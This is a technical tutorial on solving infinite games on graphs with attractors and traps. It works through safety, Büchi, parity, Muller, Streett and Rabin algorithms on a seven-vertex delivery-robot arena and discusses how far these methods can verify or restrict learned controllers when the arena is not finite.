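# Attractors and traps in graph games as a way to verify learned controllers, and where the assumption of a finite arena fails

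## The question, and the background it needs

In an infinite game on a graph, two players move a token along the edges of a directed graph forever, and the token's path decides who wins. Computer scientists have studied these games since the 1960s, mostly to model programs that run indefinitely in a changing environment. Algorithms solve them on finite graphs using attractors and traps. An attractor is a set of vertices from which a player can force the token into a target, and a trap is a set that a player cannot leave if the opponent chooses to keep the token inside.

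Engineers originally used these algorithms to build controllers. An engineer states what a controller should do, the algorithm solves the game, and the winning strategy is the controller. Many controllers are now trained instead, and nobody has written down the rule they follow. The question is whether attractors and traps can still verify such a controller, or at least restrict it to acceptable moves, and how much of the method still works when the graph is infinite.

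### Controllers that never finish

A sorting program takes a list, returns a list and halts, so its specification only has to relate output to input. A *reactive system* has no final output. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) define it as a system whose role is to maintain an interaction with its environment, such as an operating system or a program that controls an industrial plant. Their later textbook adds air traffic control and nuclear reactors as examples. The controller is the part of such a system that makes the decisions under study, and the environment is everything the controller does not decide.

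*Infinite Games* (2016), by Zimmermann, Klein and Weinert, uses anti-lock brakes as its example. The controller reads the wheel speeds and applies the brakes for as long as the ride lasts. Every ride ends, but nobody knows in advance when, and a guarantee that the wheels never lock on an infinite run covers rides of every finite length.

Other requirements only make sense on infinite runs. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a circuit that outputs one bit for each input bit. It must answer every 1 with a 1, output at least one 1 in any three consecutive bits, and output infinitely many 0s if the input contains infinitely many 0s. A circuit that always outputs 1 breaks the last rule on any input with infinitely many 0s, but an observer can't prove this from finitely many outputs, because the circuit might still start outputting 0s. A correct circuit copies its input, except that it outputs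 1 whenever its last two outputs were both 0.

For this reason Manna and Pnueli treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. A program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. If a program halts, they extend its run by repeating the last state forever. They also point out that it is easy to leave something out of a specification. Suppose two processes share a resource, and the specification forbids them to use it at the same time but doesn't require that each gets a turn. A program in which neither process ever uses the resource meets this specification, just as a delivery robot that never leaves its dock can meet a specification that only rules out bad events. The specification includes a *safety* property, which requires that something bad never happens, but lacks a *liveness* property, which requires that something good eventually happens.

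### An arena for a delivery robot

The *arena* is the directed graph on which the game takes place. It has a finite set $V$ of vertices, each belonging to either the controller or the environment, and every vertex has at least one outgoing edge. The player who owns the current vertex picks the next edge. The controller is also called the system, Player 0, Eve or Even.

The running example is a delivery robot with seven vertices:

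| Vertex | Owner | Edges to |
|---|---|---|
| dock | controller | dock, hall |
| hall | controller | dock, crossing |
| crossing | environment | goal, hall |
| goal | controller | junction |
| junction | controller | hall, lift |
| lift | environment | goal, crash |
| crash | controller | crash |

The robot leaves its dock through the hall and comes to a crossing, where traffic either lets it through to the goal or sends it back. After a delivery, it moves on to the junction. From there it can return to the hall or take the lift, which either brings it straight to the goal or breaks down with the robot inside. The crash position loops back to itself because an arena has no dead ends, so the play continues with the robot still wrecked.

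A *play* is an infinite path through the arena, such as dock, hall, crossing, hall, crossing, goal, junction, hall, and so on. A *strategy* for a player is a function that takes any finite history ending in one of that player's vertices and returns an edge out of that vertex. There are infinitely many such histories, so a strategy is a very large object. A *positional* strategy depends only on the current vertex. The robot has a choice only at dock, hall and junction, with two edges at each, so it has eight positional strategies.

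A positional strategy may not be enough. Suppose the robot should visit both the dock and the crossing infinitely often. A positional strategy always makes the same choice in the hall, so the robot eventually stops visiting one of the two places. To alternate between them, it needs *memory*, in this case a single bit that records which place it visited last. In general, a strategy with finite memory has a finite set of memory states, a rule that updates the state after each move, and a choice of edge for each pair of vertex and memory state. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Games on Graphs* with a smaller arena, a single vertex with two loops that the player must both use infinitely often.

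The *objective* is the set of plays that count as a win for the controller. All other plays are wins for the environment. A player's strategy is *winning* from a vertex if every play that starts there and follows the strategy is a win for that player, whatever the other player does. The vertices from which a player has a winning strategy form that player's *winning region*. A winning strategy for the controller must therefore succeed even if the environment turns the robot back at the crossing every time, however unlikely that is. This standard is sensible even if the environment has no aims, because treating it as an opponent means asking for a guarantee that assumes nothing about its behaviour.

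The two winning regions cannot overlap. If both players had a winning strategy from the same vertex, playing one against the other would produce a single play that both of them win. When the players take turns and see everything that has happened, the two regions together cover the whole arena. Such games are *determined*, meaning that from each vertex, one of the players has a winning strategy. This follows from the Borel determinacy theorem, which covers every objective in the list below, as Bertrand and colleagues explain. So if the controller cannot win from a vertex, the environment has a winning strategy from there, and that strategy shows why the controller fails. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, neither player has a winning strategy, because the moves are simultaneous.

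The Büchi–Landweber theorem is a more practical result for finite arenas. It covers *omega-regular* objectives, which a finite automaton reading infinite sequences can recognise. As Zimmermann and colleagues state it, games with these objectives are determined, finite-memory strategies suffice to win them, and an algorithm can compute such strategies.

### The objectives

Manna and Pnueli sort properties by whether the good thing must happen always, at least once, infinitely often, or permanently from some point on. The objectives in graph games refine this scheme. $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)$ denotes the set of vertices that a play $\rho$ visits infinitely often.

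- *Safety*: the play never visits a given set of bad vertices. The robot never enters crash.
- *Reachability*: the play visits a target set at least once. The robot makes one delivery.
- *Büchi*: the play visits a target set $F$ infinitely often, so $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho) \cap F \neq \emptyset$. The robot keeps delivering, with no last delivery. The complementary kind of demand, co-Büchi, is that the play visits a given set only finitely often.
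- *Parity*: each vertex carries a number, and the highest number in $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)$ must be even. Give goal the number 2, crash the number 3 and all other vertices the number 1. The robot then has to visit the goal infinitely often, and endless visits to crash would outweigh any number of deliveries.
- *Rabin*: there is a list of pairs $(E_i, F_i)$, and for at least one pair the play visits $E_i$ finitely often and $F_i$ infinitely often. With the pairs ({lift}, {goal}) and ({crossing}, {dock}), the robot must either deliver forever and eventually stop using the lift, or give up on the crossing and keep returning to its dock.
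- *Streett*: there is a list of pairs $(R_i, G_i)$, and for every pair, if the play visits $R_i$ infinitely often then it also visits $G_i$ infinitely often. With the pair ({crossing}, {goal}), a robot that tries the crossing again and again must get through again and again.
- *Muller*: there is a list of vertex sets, and $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)$ must be exactly one of them. If the list contains only {hall, crossing, goal, junction}, the robot must settle into the delivery round and eventually leave both dock and lift alone.

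Some of these objectives are complements of each other. If the controller has a safety objective, the environment has a reachability objective, and Rabin and Streett are paired in the same way. The complement of a parity objective is also a parity objective, because adding 1 to every number swaps the players. Büchi is parity with only the numbers 1 and 2, and every objective in the list that depends only on $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)$ is a Muller objective. Some authors require the lowest number to be even. Bertrand and colleagues put the labels on edges, which slightly changes how much memory a strategy needs.

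### From a formula to a larger arena

People rarely write specifications as lists of vertex sets. They write formulas, usually in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds the operators *next*, *eventually*, *always* and *until* to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, gives the example of an office robot that must always eventually visit office 1 and always eventually visit office 2. Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton on infinite sequences. The automaton for the two offices has three states, and a run that keeps visiting both offices cycles through all three, passing the accepting state each time. To use an automaton in a game, we take its product with the arena. Each vertex of the product is a pair $(v, q)$ of a vertex and an automaton state, and belongs to the player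 who owns $v$. For every edge from $v$ to $v'$, the product has an edge from $(v, q)$ to $(v', q')$, where $q'$ is the state the automaton enters from $q$ as it reads that move. The new objective is the automaton's acceptance condition. The automaton should be deterministic, so that each play produces exactly one run. The controller then wins the original game if and only if it wins the product from the corresponding starting pair, and each vertex of the product includes the information about the past that the objective needs. A three-state automaton turns the robot's seven vertices into 21. Long formulas can lead to far larger products, because the size of the parity automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) note in *SemML 2.0*, a paper on a tool that builds the automaton piece by piece to try to avoid building all of it.

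### What a learned policy is

A policy is a function from observations to actions. For a *learned* policy, a programmer chooses only the general form of the function, which today is nearly always a neural network made of many layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step between layers. Training then adjusts the weights to raise a numerical reward, in reinforcement learning, or to bring the output closer to recorded demonstrations, in imitation learning. The result is a long list of numbers, and one can run the function without being able to say what rule it follows.

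In the theory of games, a learned controller is a strategy like any other. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, uses "policy", "strategy" and "controller" interchangeably for a function from the state to an action. A policy that sees only the current vertex is a positional strategy, while one with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, is a strategy with memory. A learned controller differs in how much is known about its function. Manganaris and colleagues note that neural networks are hard to interpret, do badly in situations unlike their training data, and can be misled by small deliberate changes to the input. Reward is not a specification either, since a policy can collect it in ways nobody intended.

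### Three questions about one policy

Suppose training has produced a policy that sends the robot from dock to hall, from hall to crossing, and from junction to lift. The specification requires the robot to deliver infinitely often and never crash.

Verification means checking whether a given policy satisfies the specification. Fixing the policy determines all the controller's choices and gives the *closed loop*, a graph in which only the environment still chooses. The policy satisfies the specification exactly when every infinite path in this graph from the starting vertices satisfies it.

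*Could any policy satisfy it?* Now both players choose, and the answer depends only on the arena and the specification. The literature calls the specification *realizable* if the answer is yes. In a small realizable example from Křetínský and colleagues, the system must grant each request from the environment in the next step and grant nothing otherwise. The system can do this by remembering whether a request came in the previous step. If a specification is unrealizable, more training will not help, and someone has to change the specification or the environment.

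*Can this policy be restricted so that it satisfies the specification?* Somebody might want to keep the trained policy for its speed or skill and only forbid certain moves, for instance with a shield, a component that overrides actions that would break the specification. For the robot, one might forbid the edge from junction to lift, and then ask whether that is enough and whether it is more than necessary. If the specification is unrealizable, no policy satisfies it, restricted or not. Restriction is worth considering when the specification is realizable but the policy fails verification.

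People often confuse verification with realizability, and recent work on hardware design shows why the difference matters. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) uses large reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before answering, to write circuits for LTL specifications. If the model judges a specification unrealizable, it writes a strategy for the environment instead. A model checker, a program that examines all possible runs of a design, then either proves the proposal correct or returns a run that violates the specification, in which case the language model tries again. On 1,586 specifications from a 2025 competition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 with two rounds of this feedback, compared with 1,297 for the best dedicated tool in the competition. Only the verification step guarantees that an answer is correct, and it checks a finished proposal without having to search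 for one. Determinacy matters here too, because it ensures that every unrealizable specification has a winning strategy for the environment, which can be checked just as a circuit can.

### What "finite arena" assumes

Zimmermann and colleagues define an arena as finite, and Bertrand and colleagues assume finite arenas for much of their textbook. For an algorithm that has to run on a real system, assuming a finite arena involves three separate assumptions: the arena has finitely many vertices, a computer can list them, and somebody knows the edges.

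One of the circuits in *Natural Synthesis* shows that an arena can have finitely many vertices and still be too large to list. The circuit waits until each of 27 clients has reported that it is finished. It stores one bit per client, so its register can hold $2^{27}$ different contents, about 134 million, which a computer can list. With 270 clients the number is about $1.9 \times 10^{81}$, too many to ever list. If the design has to work for any number of clients, no single finite arena covers all the cases. Verifying a design for all numbers at once is then undecidable, so *Natural Synthesis* tests individual numbers up to a maximum. Even a single robot has infinitely many states if its position is a pair of real numbers.

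In all these variants of the circuit, the edges are known exactly. The robot's arena can have the opposite problem. It has only seven vertices, but the edge from lift to crash is a claim about a real machine, and an engineer who has watched the lift work a thousand times might have left it out. A simulator may have edges that the building lacks. A neural network may stand in for the transition relation, and then the edges can be found only one at a time, by running the network, so nobody has an overview of them.

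Manganaris and colleagues reviewed verification methods that replace the robot's surroundings with a finite model, and called the assumption that such a model can be faithful "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". They add that these models tend to grow very large, so a model faithful enough to trust may have too many states to list.

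## Attractors and traps on a finite graph

The robot's arena satisfies all three assumptions if the table of its edges is correct. On such an arena, a computer can solve reachability, safety and Büchi games completely with little more than one operation, the computation of an attractor, which works backwards from the target. In the introduction to the published edition of *Games on Graphs*, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time algorithm for this "the most fundamental result in the book". The idea goes back to Zermelo's backward induction of 1913. Bertrand and colleagues trace the words "attractor" and "trap" to a 1998 paper by Zielonka on Muller games.

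### Building an attractor in stages

Let $P$ be either of the two players and $X$ a set of vertices. From some vertices, $P$ can make sure that the very next vertex lies in $X$:

$$\mathrm{Pre}_P(X) = \{v \in V_P : \text{some successor of } v \text{ is in } X\} \cup \{v \notin V_P : \text{every successor of } v \text{ is in } X\}$$

Here $V_P$ is the set of vertices that belong to $P$. $P$ needs at least one good edge at each of its own vertices and needs every edge to be good at each of the opponent's vertices.

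To compute the attractor of a target $T$, start with $A_0 = T$ and repeat $A_{k+1} = A_k \cup \mathrm{Pre}_P(A_k)$ until a round adds no vertices. The final set is the attractor, $\mathrm{Attr}_P(T)$. The *stage* of a vertex is the round in which it is added, and the vertices of $T$ have stage 0.

The controller's attractor to the crossing is built in stages. The hall enters at stage 1 because the controller owns it and it has an edge to the crossing. The dock and the junction enter at stage 2 because each has an edge to the hall. The goal enters at stage 3 because its only edge leads to the junction. The lift stays out because the environment owns it and can move from it to the crash, whose only edge leads back to itself.

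The table gives the stages for this attractor and for two others that come up below. A dash means that the vertex is outside.

| Vertex | Controller's attractor to crossing | Environment's attractor to crash | Controller's attractor to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock | 2 | – | – |
| hall | 1 | – | – |
| crossing | 0 | – | – |
| goal | 3 | – | 0 |
| junction | 2 | – | – |
| lift | – | 1 | – |
| crash | – | 0 | – |

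The stages also give player $P$ a strategy. At each of its own vertices with stage $k+1$, $P$ moves to a successor with stage $k$ or lower, which must exist for the vertex to have stage $k+1$. At an opponent's vertex with stage $k+1$, every edge leads to stage $k$ or lower. The stage therefore drops with every move, so a play that starts at stage $k$ reaches the target within $k$ moves. The strategy is positional because each choice depends only on the current vertex.

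Staying inside the attractor does not guarantee that $P$ reaches the target. The dock and all its successors, which include the dock itself, are in the controller's attractor to the crossing, so a robot that repeats the dock's self-loop forever stays in the attractor but never reaches the crossing. Following the stages prevents this, because the robot must move from the dock to the hall and then to the crossing.

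### Counting instead of rescanning

A program that re-examines every edge in every round can take time proportional to $nm$, where $n$ is the number of vertices and $m$ the number of edges. The usual algorithm avoids this by keeping a counter at each of the opponent's vertices.

1. For every vertex, store a list of its predecessors. For every vertex of the opponent, set a counter to its number of outgoing edges.
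2. Mark the target vertices as inside, with stage 0, and put them in a queue.
3. Take the next vertex $v$ from the queue and go through those of its predecessors that are still outside. If a predecessor belongs to $P$, mark it as inside. If it belongs to the opponent, subtract 1 from its counter, and mark it as inside only when the counter reaches 0. Each newly marked vertex gets a stage one higher than that of $v$ and joins the end of the queue.
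4. Stop when the queue is empty.

A counter at 0 means that every edge the opponent can take from that vertex leads into the attractor. Each vertex leaves the queue at most once, and the algorithm processes an edge only when the vertex it points to leaves the queue, so it processes each edge at most once. Setting up the lists and counters takes one pass over the edges. Since every vertex has an outgoing edge, $n \leq m$, and the total time is $O(m)$.

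*An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2011) gives a tighter bound on the search, which takes time proportional to the number of edges that enter the attractor. To compute the environment's attractor to crash, the algorithm starts at crash and finds the lift among its predecessors. The environment owns the lift, so the lift joins the attractor immediately. The lift's only predecessor is the junction, where the controller has two edges, so the counter drops from 2 to 1 and the search ends after examining three of the arena's twelve edges.

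A linear-time algorithm can still be slow if the graph has very many edges. In the model used in *Rabin Games Revisited* (Di Stasio and Vardi, 2026), both players choose an action at every state, and the pair of actions determines the next state. The transition table has an entry for every combination of a state, a controller action and an environment action. If each player sets ten bits per move, each state has $2^{20}$ entries, about a million. Di Stasio and Vardi point out that in synthesis the number of actions is exponential in the size of the specification formula, and that some recent tools list the states explicitly but store the actions in compressed form.

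### Traps

A set $X$ is a *trap* for player $P$ if it satisfies two conditions:

- at every vertex of $P$ in $X$, all edges stay in $X$;
- at every vertex of the opponent in $X$, at least one edge stays in $X$.

The opponent keeps the token in $X$ by always choosing an edge that stays.

The complement of $\mathrm{Attr}_P(T)$ is always a trap for $P$. Let $v$ be a vertex outside the attractor. If $v$ belongs to $P$, all its edges stay outside, because an edge to an attractor vertex with stage $k$ would have put $v$ in the attractor by stage $k+1$. If $v$ belongs to the opponent, at least one of its edges stays outside. Otherwise all its successors would be in the attractor, and $v$ would have entered by stage $k+1$, where $k$ is the highest stage among them.

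Computing the attractor solves a reachability game. Player $P$ wins from every vertex of the attractor by always moving to a vertex added at an earlier stage, and the opponent wins from every other vertex by keeping the play in the trap. Both strategies are positional.

Conversely, Blumensath proves in *Combinatorial Games* that every trap for $P$ is the complement of an attractor of $P$. If $X$ is a trap for $P$, then $P$ cannot force the token out of $X$, so the attractor of the set of vertices outside $X$ is that set itself, and its complement is $X$.

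A trap is also an arena. Every vertex in it has at least one edge that stays inside, so deleting the rest of the graph creates no dead ends and an algorithm can continue on the smaller arena. If $X$ is a trap for the environment, a winning strategy for the controller inside $X$ also wins in the full arena, because the environment cannot leave $X$. But a winning strategy for the environment inside $X$ may fail in the full arena, because the controller may have edges out of $X$.

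*Alternating Traps in Muller and Parity Games* (Grinshpun, Phalitnonkiat et al., 2013) states that a trap for a player within a trap for the same player is also a trap for that player in the full arena. The intersection of two traps for the same player, however, may not be a trap. For example, {dock, hall} and {hall, crossing, goal, junction} are both traps for the environment, but their intersection is the hall alone, which has no edge to itself, so the robot cannot stay there.

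### The safety game

In a safety game, the environment wins exactly from its attractor to the bad vertices. The controller wins from all other vertices, which form a trap for the environment.

For the robot, the environment's attractor to crash is {crash, lift}, and the other five vertices are the controller's winning region. The controller's only edge out of that region runs from junction to lift. Forbidding that edge is enough to make the trained policy safe from any of the five vertices, and it is necessary because the environment can crash the robot once it is in the lift. The policy's choices at the other vertices do not affect safety, whether or not they depend on memory.

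The safety strategy is much more permissive than the reachability strategy, which has to make progress at every move. The complement of the attractor is also the largest trap for the environment that excludes the crash, since the environment can't force a crash from any vertex in such a trap. Smaller traps are also enough to prove safety, but they allow the robot less freedom. The dock alone is such a trap, but a robot that never leaves it can't do any useful work.

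Finding the largest trap requires an attractor computation, but confirming that a proposed set is a trap only requires checking the edges of each vertex in it once. This separate check is useful even when the algorithm is known to be correct, because the implementation can still be faulty. Van Dijk (2018) makes this point in *Oink*, a paper on a solver for parity games, and used a fast verifier included with Oink to check every solution the solver produced.

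### Delivering forever

In a Büchi game, forcing one visit to the target set $F$ is not enough, because it may leave the token somewhere from which a second is impossible. The classical algorithm, which Chatterjee and Henzinger describe before improving on it, removes such vertices in rounds:

1. Compute the controller's attractor to $F$ in the current arena.
2. If the attractor is the whole current arena, stop. The controller wins from every vertex that is left.
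3. Otherwise, the rest of the arena is a trap for the controller without any vertex of $F$, so the environment wins there. Compute the environment's attractor to that trap, remove it, and start again with what is left.

The vertices left after each removal form a trap for the environment, and so a smaller arena. When the algorithm stops, the controller can force a visit to $F$ from every vertex in the remaining arena. After each visit, it takes any edge that stays in the remaining arena and forces the next visit. A trap for the environment within another such trap is also a trap in the larger arena, so the remaining arena is a trap for the environment in the original arena, and the same strategy works there. From a removed vertex, the controller can sometimes escape the environment's current strategy, but only into a part that the algorithm removed in an earlier round. It can therefore escape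 only finitely often, and after the last escape the play visits $F$ at most finitely often.

Let $F$ contain only the goal. No controller vertex has an edge to the goal. The crossing and the lift do, but the environment owns both and can move elsewhere from each. The controller's attractor to the goal is therefore the goal alone, and the other six vertices are a trap in which the environment wins. From the goal the robot can only move to the junction, which is in that trap, so the environment's attractor to the trap also contains the goal. No vertices remain after one round, so the robot cannot win from any vertex. The environment wins by always sending the robot from the crossing back to the hall and always crashing it when it is in the lift.

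The trained policy's specification is therefore unrealizable in this arena. Forbidding the lift makes the policy safe, but no policy can guarantee the deliveries unless an engineer assumes something about the traffic or weakens the requirement.

A weaker demand is that the robot try the crossing infinitely often. The controller's attractor to crossing contains every vertex except lift and crash. The environment's attractor to those two adds no other vertices, because the controller can still move from junction to hall, so the algorithm removes only lift and crash. In the second round, the controller's attractor to crossing is the whole remaining arena, so the controller wins from all five vertices. Its strategy is to move from dock to hall, hall to crossing, goal to junction and junction to hall, which also ensures that the robot never crashes.

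Each round takes $O(m)$ time and removes at least one vertex, so the algorithm takes $O(nm)$ time. Chatterjee and Henzinger lowered this to $O(n^2)$ by finding the vertices to remove more efficiently. For an arena with 10,000 vertices and a million edges, the bound falls by a factor of 100, constants aside. They also gave algorithms that update the winning region as an engineer deletes the controller's edges one by one, or adds them one by one. These take $O(n)$ time per edge on average, which is much faster than solving the game again after each deletion.

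The same region has a compact description as a formula, which *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) gives among other standard constructions. With $C$ for the controller, it is

$$\nu X.\, \mu Y.\, (F \cap \mathrm{Pre}_C(X)) \cup \mathrm{Pre}_C(Y)$$

where $\mu$ stands for the smallest set that satisfies the equation and $\nu$ for the largest. The inner part is an attractor whose target consists of the vertices in $F$ from which the controller can force the next move into $X$. The outer part starts with $X = V$ and shrinks it until it stops changing. For deliveries, $X$ shrinks from all seven vertices to the goal alone, and then to the empty set, because the goal has no edge to itself. Parity, Rabin, Streett and Muller games need a recursion, but its building blocks are still attractors and the arenas that remain when one removes them.

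### The steps that use finiteness

Most of these arguments look at one vertex and its edges at a time. They rely on a finite arena in the following places:

- *Termination.* Every round of the attractor computation except the last adds a vertex, so a nonempty target needs at most $n-1$ rounds that add anything. Every round of the Büchi algorithm except the last removes a vertex. With infinitely many vertices, neither computation has to end.
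- *The highest stage.* The proof that the complement is a trap takes the highest stage among a vertex's successors. A vertex with infinitely many successors may not have one, and on infinite graphs the stages may have to continue past all the natural numbers.
- *The counters.* A counter has to start at a finite number, and that number has to be right.
- *Listing predecessors.* The algorithm runs backwards along the edges. A simulator typically computes what follows a given state, and offers no list of the states that could have come before it.
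- *Recurrence.* If a play visits a finite set $F$ infinitely often, it visits some single vertex of $F$ infinitely often. In an infinite set it might visit a new vertex each time, so $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho) \cap F$ could be empty even though the visits never stop.

The counters and predecessor lists also depend on someone knowing all the edges. If the engineer leaves out the edge from lift to crash, the lift's counter starts at 1 instead of 2 and drops to 0 as soon as the algorithm processes the goal. The controller's attractor to goal then becomes goal, lift and junction, and the Büchi algorithm finds that the controller wins from all three by cycling from goal to junction to lift and back. The trained policy follows the same cycle, so a correct computation on the wrong graph would falsely certify that the policy delivers forever from the goal without crashing.

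## Solving parity, Rabin, Streett and Muller games by recursion

In the Büchi algorithm, the environment wins everywhere outside the controller's attractor to the target. In a parity game with more than two numbers, it is not obvious who wins outside the attractor, so the algorithm has to call itself to determine the winner. McNaughton devised this recursion for Muller games and Zielonka later reworked it, but it is easiest to follow for parity games.

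### The recursion for parity games

A vertex or a set of vertices *recurs* in a play if the play visits it infinitely often. Let $d$ be the highest number in the arena, let $P$ be the player who wins if $d$ recurs (the controller if $d$ is even, the environment if it is odd), and let $Q$ be the opponent.

1. Let $U$ be the set of vertices with number $d$, and compute $A = \mathrm{Attr}_P(U)$.
2. Solve the rest of the arena, $V \setminus A$, with the same algorithm. The number $d$ no longer occurs there.
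3. If $Q$ wins from no vertex of the rest, stop. $P$ wins from every vertex of the current arena.
4. Otherwise let $W$ be the region that $Q$ wins in the rest. Compute $B = \mathrm{Attr}_Q(W)$, award $B$ to $Q$, and start again from step 1 on $V \setminus B$.

The recursion bottoms out at the empty arena. With only the numbers 1 and 2, it is the Büchi algorithm.

Suppose the robot should keep trying the crossing and eventually stop going back to its dock. The crossing gets the number 2, the dock and the crash get 3, and every other vertex gets 1. The highest number is odd, so $P$ is the environment, and its attractor to the dock and the crash also contains the lift. The remaining vertices are {hall, crossing, goal, junction}, and their highest number is 2. The controller's attractor to the crossing covers all four, so the controller wins from each of them. In step 4, the controller's attractor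 to this region adds the dock, because the robot can drive from there to the hall. Only the lift and the crash remain, and the environment wins from both.

The controller therefore wins from five vertices, including the dock, even though the dock's number is bad for the controller. A few visits to the dock do no harm as long as the robot can then leave and never return.

The algorithm is correct because each removal leaves a trap, the first for $P$ and the second for $Q$. $P$ cannot leave $V \setminus A$, so $Q$ also wins $W$ in the full arena, and it wins $B$ by forcing the token into $W$. $Q$ cannot leave $V \setminus B$, so $P$ wins in the full arena wherever it wins in $V \setminus B$. $Q$'s wins in $V \setminus B$ also hold in the full arena, because $P$ can leave that set only by entering $B$, where $Q$ wins.

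In step 3, $P$ combines two strategies. Inside $V \setminus A$ it follows the winning strategy from the recursive call, and inside $A$ it follows the attractor strategy to reach $U$. From $U$ it can take any edge. If the play enters $A$ infinitely often, then $d$ occurs infinitely often and $P$ wins, because $d$ is the highest number in the arena. Otherwise the play eventually stays in $V \setminus A$, where the recursive strategy wins. Both strategies depend only on the current vertex, so both players have positional winning strategies in every parity game.

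Every restart removes at least one vertex, so a call makes at most $n+1$ recursive calls, each on an arena with fewer distinct numbers. With $d$ distinct numbers, the total can reach roughly $n^d$ calls.

### Muller objectives and the Zielonka tree

A Muller objective specifies, for each set of vertices, which player wins if exactly that set recurs. The *Zielonka tree* organises these sets. Its root is labelled $V$ and belongs to the player who wins if all of $V$ recurs. The children of a node are labelled with the maximal subsets of its label that the other player wins. A node has no children if its player wins every subset of its label.

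If the objective is that both the dock and the crossing recur, the controller owns the root. The root's two children are the largest sets that the environment wins, $V$ without the dock and $V$ without the crossing. The environment also wins all their subsets, so the tree stops there.

*Playing Muller Games in a Hurry* (Fearnley and Zimmermann, 2010) describes how Zielonka's algorithm uses the tree. Let $P$ be the player who owns the current node, and $Q$ the opponent. The algorithm takes one child, with label $L$, and removes $P$'s attractor to the vertices outside $L$. The remaining vertices lie inside $L$ and form a trap for $P$, so a recursive call with the child's subtree can solve the game on them. $Q$ also wins in the larger arena from every vertex that the call finds winning for $Q$. The algorithm awards $Q$ the $Q$-attractor to these vertices, removes that attractor from the arena,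 and moves on to the next child. Once it has tried every child in a row without finding a vertex from which $Q$ wins, it awards the remaining vertices to $P$.

For dock and crossing, the controller's attractor to the dock contains every vertex except lift and crash. The environment wins those two, and the algorithm removes them. From each of the five remaining vertices, the controller can force a visit to the crossing and a visit to the dock. The environment wins no further vertices in either child, so the controller wins all five.

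$P$'s strategy goes through the children in turn. For a child with label $L$, $P$ plays to win the recursive game. If $Q$ moves the token into the attractor, $P$ forces a visit to a vertex outside $L$ and then moves on to the next child. If $P$ stays with one child forever, it wins the game for that child. If $P$ keeps changing, the recurring set contains, for each child's label, a vertex outside it. Every set that $Q$ wins lies inside one of those labels, so $P$ wins the recurring set. The strategy has to remember which child is current. For the robot, this takes a single bit, which records whether to head for the dock or the crossing next.

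The tree also gives the amount of memory that player $P$ may need. A leaf counts as 1, a node of $P$ as the sum of its children, and a node of the opponent as the largest of its children. If the robot must settle into exactly {hall, crossing, goal, junction}, the root belongs to the environment and has one child, which has four leaves, one for each way of leaving out a vertex. Some arenas with this objective therefore require the controller to use four memory states. In the robot's own arena, the controller loses everywhere because the traffic can always turn the robot back. Fearnley and Zimmermann give $n \cdot n!$ as a general bound for Muller games, which is 35,280 states for seven vertices. In a parity game, every node has at most one child, so neither player needs memory.

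Fearnley and Zimmermann used the algorithm to find out when an infinite game can end early. They score a set of vertices by how many times the play has visited all of its vertices since last leaving the set. The game ends as soon as some set reaches a score of 3, and the player who owns that set wins. From every vertex, this short game has the same winner as the infinite game, and it lasts at most $3^n$ moves, or 2,187 for the robot. The theorem is about which player can win, so it doesn't provide a test for a trained policy. A policy with hidden memory may behave well for 2,187 moves and then change.

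### Streett games, pair by pair

The tree for a Streett objective with many pairs can be very large. Florian Horn published a version of the recursion in 2005 that works on the pairs themselves. A pair $(R, G)$ requires that if $R$ recurs, so does $G$. With no pairs, the controller wins everywhere. Otherwise the algorithm treats each pair as follows:

1. Remove the controller's attractor to $G$. In the rest, the environment can keep the play away from $G$ forever, so the controller has to stop visiting $R$ eventually and satisfy the other pairs as well.
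2. Within the rest, remove the environment's attractor to $R$, and solve what remains for the other $k-1$ pairs.
3. If the controller wins a region there, set aside its attractor to that region and repeat step 2 on what is left of the rest. When the controller wins nothing more, the environment wins the leftover vertices. Remove the environment's attractor to them from the full arena and start again.

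The leftover vertices are a trap for the controller, so the environment can keep the play among them. There the environment either forces infinitely many visits to $R$ without any visit to $G$, or violates one of the other pairs. When no pair gives the environment a winning vertex, the controller wins the remaining arena by going through the pairs in turn, as it does with the children of a tree node. It tracks up to $k$ pairs at the top level, $k-1$ at the next, and so on, so it needs up to $k!$ memory states.

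The single pair ({crossing}, {goal}) requires a robot that keeps trying the crossing to keep reaching the goal. The controller's attractor to the goal is the goal alone. Among the other six vertices, the environment's attractor to the crossing is the crossing alone, because the robot can turn back from the hall to the dock. Removing the crossing leaves five vertices and no pairs, so the controller wins from all five. Its attractor to these five also includes the crossing, whose only remaining edge leads to the hall. The controller wins from all seven vertices. It can do this by parking the robot in the dock, and a wrecked robot also satisfies the rule, which is the loophole Manna and Pnueli warned about.

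### Assumptions about the traffic produce Rabin objectives

The same pair is more useful as an assumption about the environment. The robot cannot guarantee deliveries because the traffic may turn it back every time. An engineer might be willing to assume that if the robot keeps meeting traffic at the crossing, it gets through infinitely often, and require infinitely many deliveries only under that assumption.

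The robot now wins a play if the assumption fails or if it delivers infinitely often. The assumption fails exactly when the crossing recurs and the goal does not. In Rabin form, where a pair $(E, F)$ asks for finitely many visits to $E$ and infinitely many to $F$, the objective is therefore

$$(E_1, F_1) = (\{\text{goal}\}, \{\text{crossing}\}), \qquad (E_2, F_2) = (\emptyset, \{\text{goal}\}).$$

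In general, $k$ Streett assumptions and one Büchi requirement give $k+1$ Rabin pairs. Each assumption contributes a pair that describes its failure, and the requirement contributes one with an empty $E$.

A set of vertices satisfies neither of the robot's pairs if it contains neither crossing nor goal, so the controller's root node has one child, {dock, hall, junction, lift, crash}. The controller's attractor to crossing and goal adds the hall, then the dock and the junction. The environment wins lift and crash, which stay outside the attractor. The controller wins the other five vertices, whereas it won none without the assumption. The positional strategy from the earlier Büchi game, which keeps the robot trying the crossing, also wins here.

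The trained policy still fails, because it takes the lift from the junction and the assumption is only about the crossing. To approve the policy unchanged, the engineer would also have to make an assumption about the lift.

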